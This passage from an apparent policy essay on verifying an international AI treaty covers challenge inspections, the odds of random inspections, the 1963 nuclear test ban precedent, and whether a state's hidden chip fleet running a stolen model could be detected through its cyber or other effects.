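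The treaty would therefore also allow challenge inspections, in which one party demands access to a site that another hasn't declared. According to MIRI, the United States and China could choose sites at random or on suspicion.

Random inspections would rarely find a hidden site. Suppose a state had 30 hidden sites among 10,000 buildings that looked similar from above. Seven random inspections a year would have about a 2% chance of finding one, and a 95% chance would take roughly 1,000 inspections. Inspectors therefore need a lead from an informer, an intelligence agency or a satellite image, and they must arrive before the state can move the chips. A state could also refuse them entry. Baker and colleagues note that a treaty could treat refusal as a violation, but a government with a secret military site might refuse even if it had no AI chips there.

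In early 1963, during negotiations over a complete ban on nuclear tests, Washington asked for seven inspections a year and Moscow offered three. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) uses the dispute to argue that science alone can't determine how much checking is enough. Instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, and inspections could also be used for spying, so each government had to decide how much doubt it could accept. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests. An AI treaty could make a similar compromise by limiting only sites large enough to find, but at present this would exempt most of the military and cyber fleets.

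### Could the effects of use give the fleet away?

Other governments might notice the effects of a stolen model, since it does the state little good unless it changes something. Baker and colleagues suggest looking for economic, scientific or military effects, but warn that these may appear only after the harm is done. A state that used the model only for AI research might show no visible effects for a long time, and better war plans would be hard to trace to a model.

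Cyber operations are the most likely to attract attention, because the agents have to enter other people's networks. Anthropic saw the 2025 campaign, but no AI company would see a stolen copy being used, so only the victims could report the attacks. They might conclude from the speed of the attacks that AI was responsible, but open-weight models are only months behind the frontier, so the state could claim to be using a legal model. That claim would be less believable if the attacks were far beyond what any public model could do, though the state could still say it had run a weaker model for longer on each problem.

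Proof that a state was using the stolen model wouldn't show where the fleet was, because attackers normally work through other people's computers. That proof could still justify a challenge inspection or persuade intelligence agencies to search harder.

Daley argues that discovering a forbidden training run after someone has finished and copied the model provides information but no warning. A stolen model has already been copied before the search begins. Finding the fleet late is still useful, because the state needs those chips to continue its work. But unless inspectors also found every copy of the weights, the state could start again if it had more chips elsewhere.
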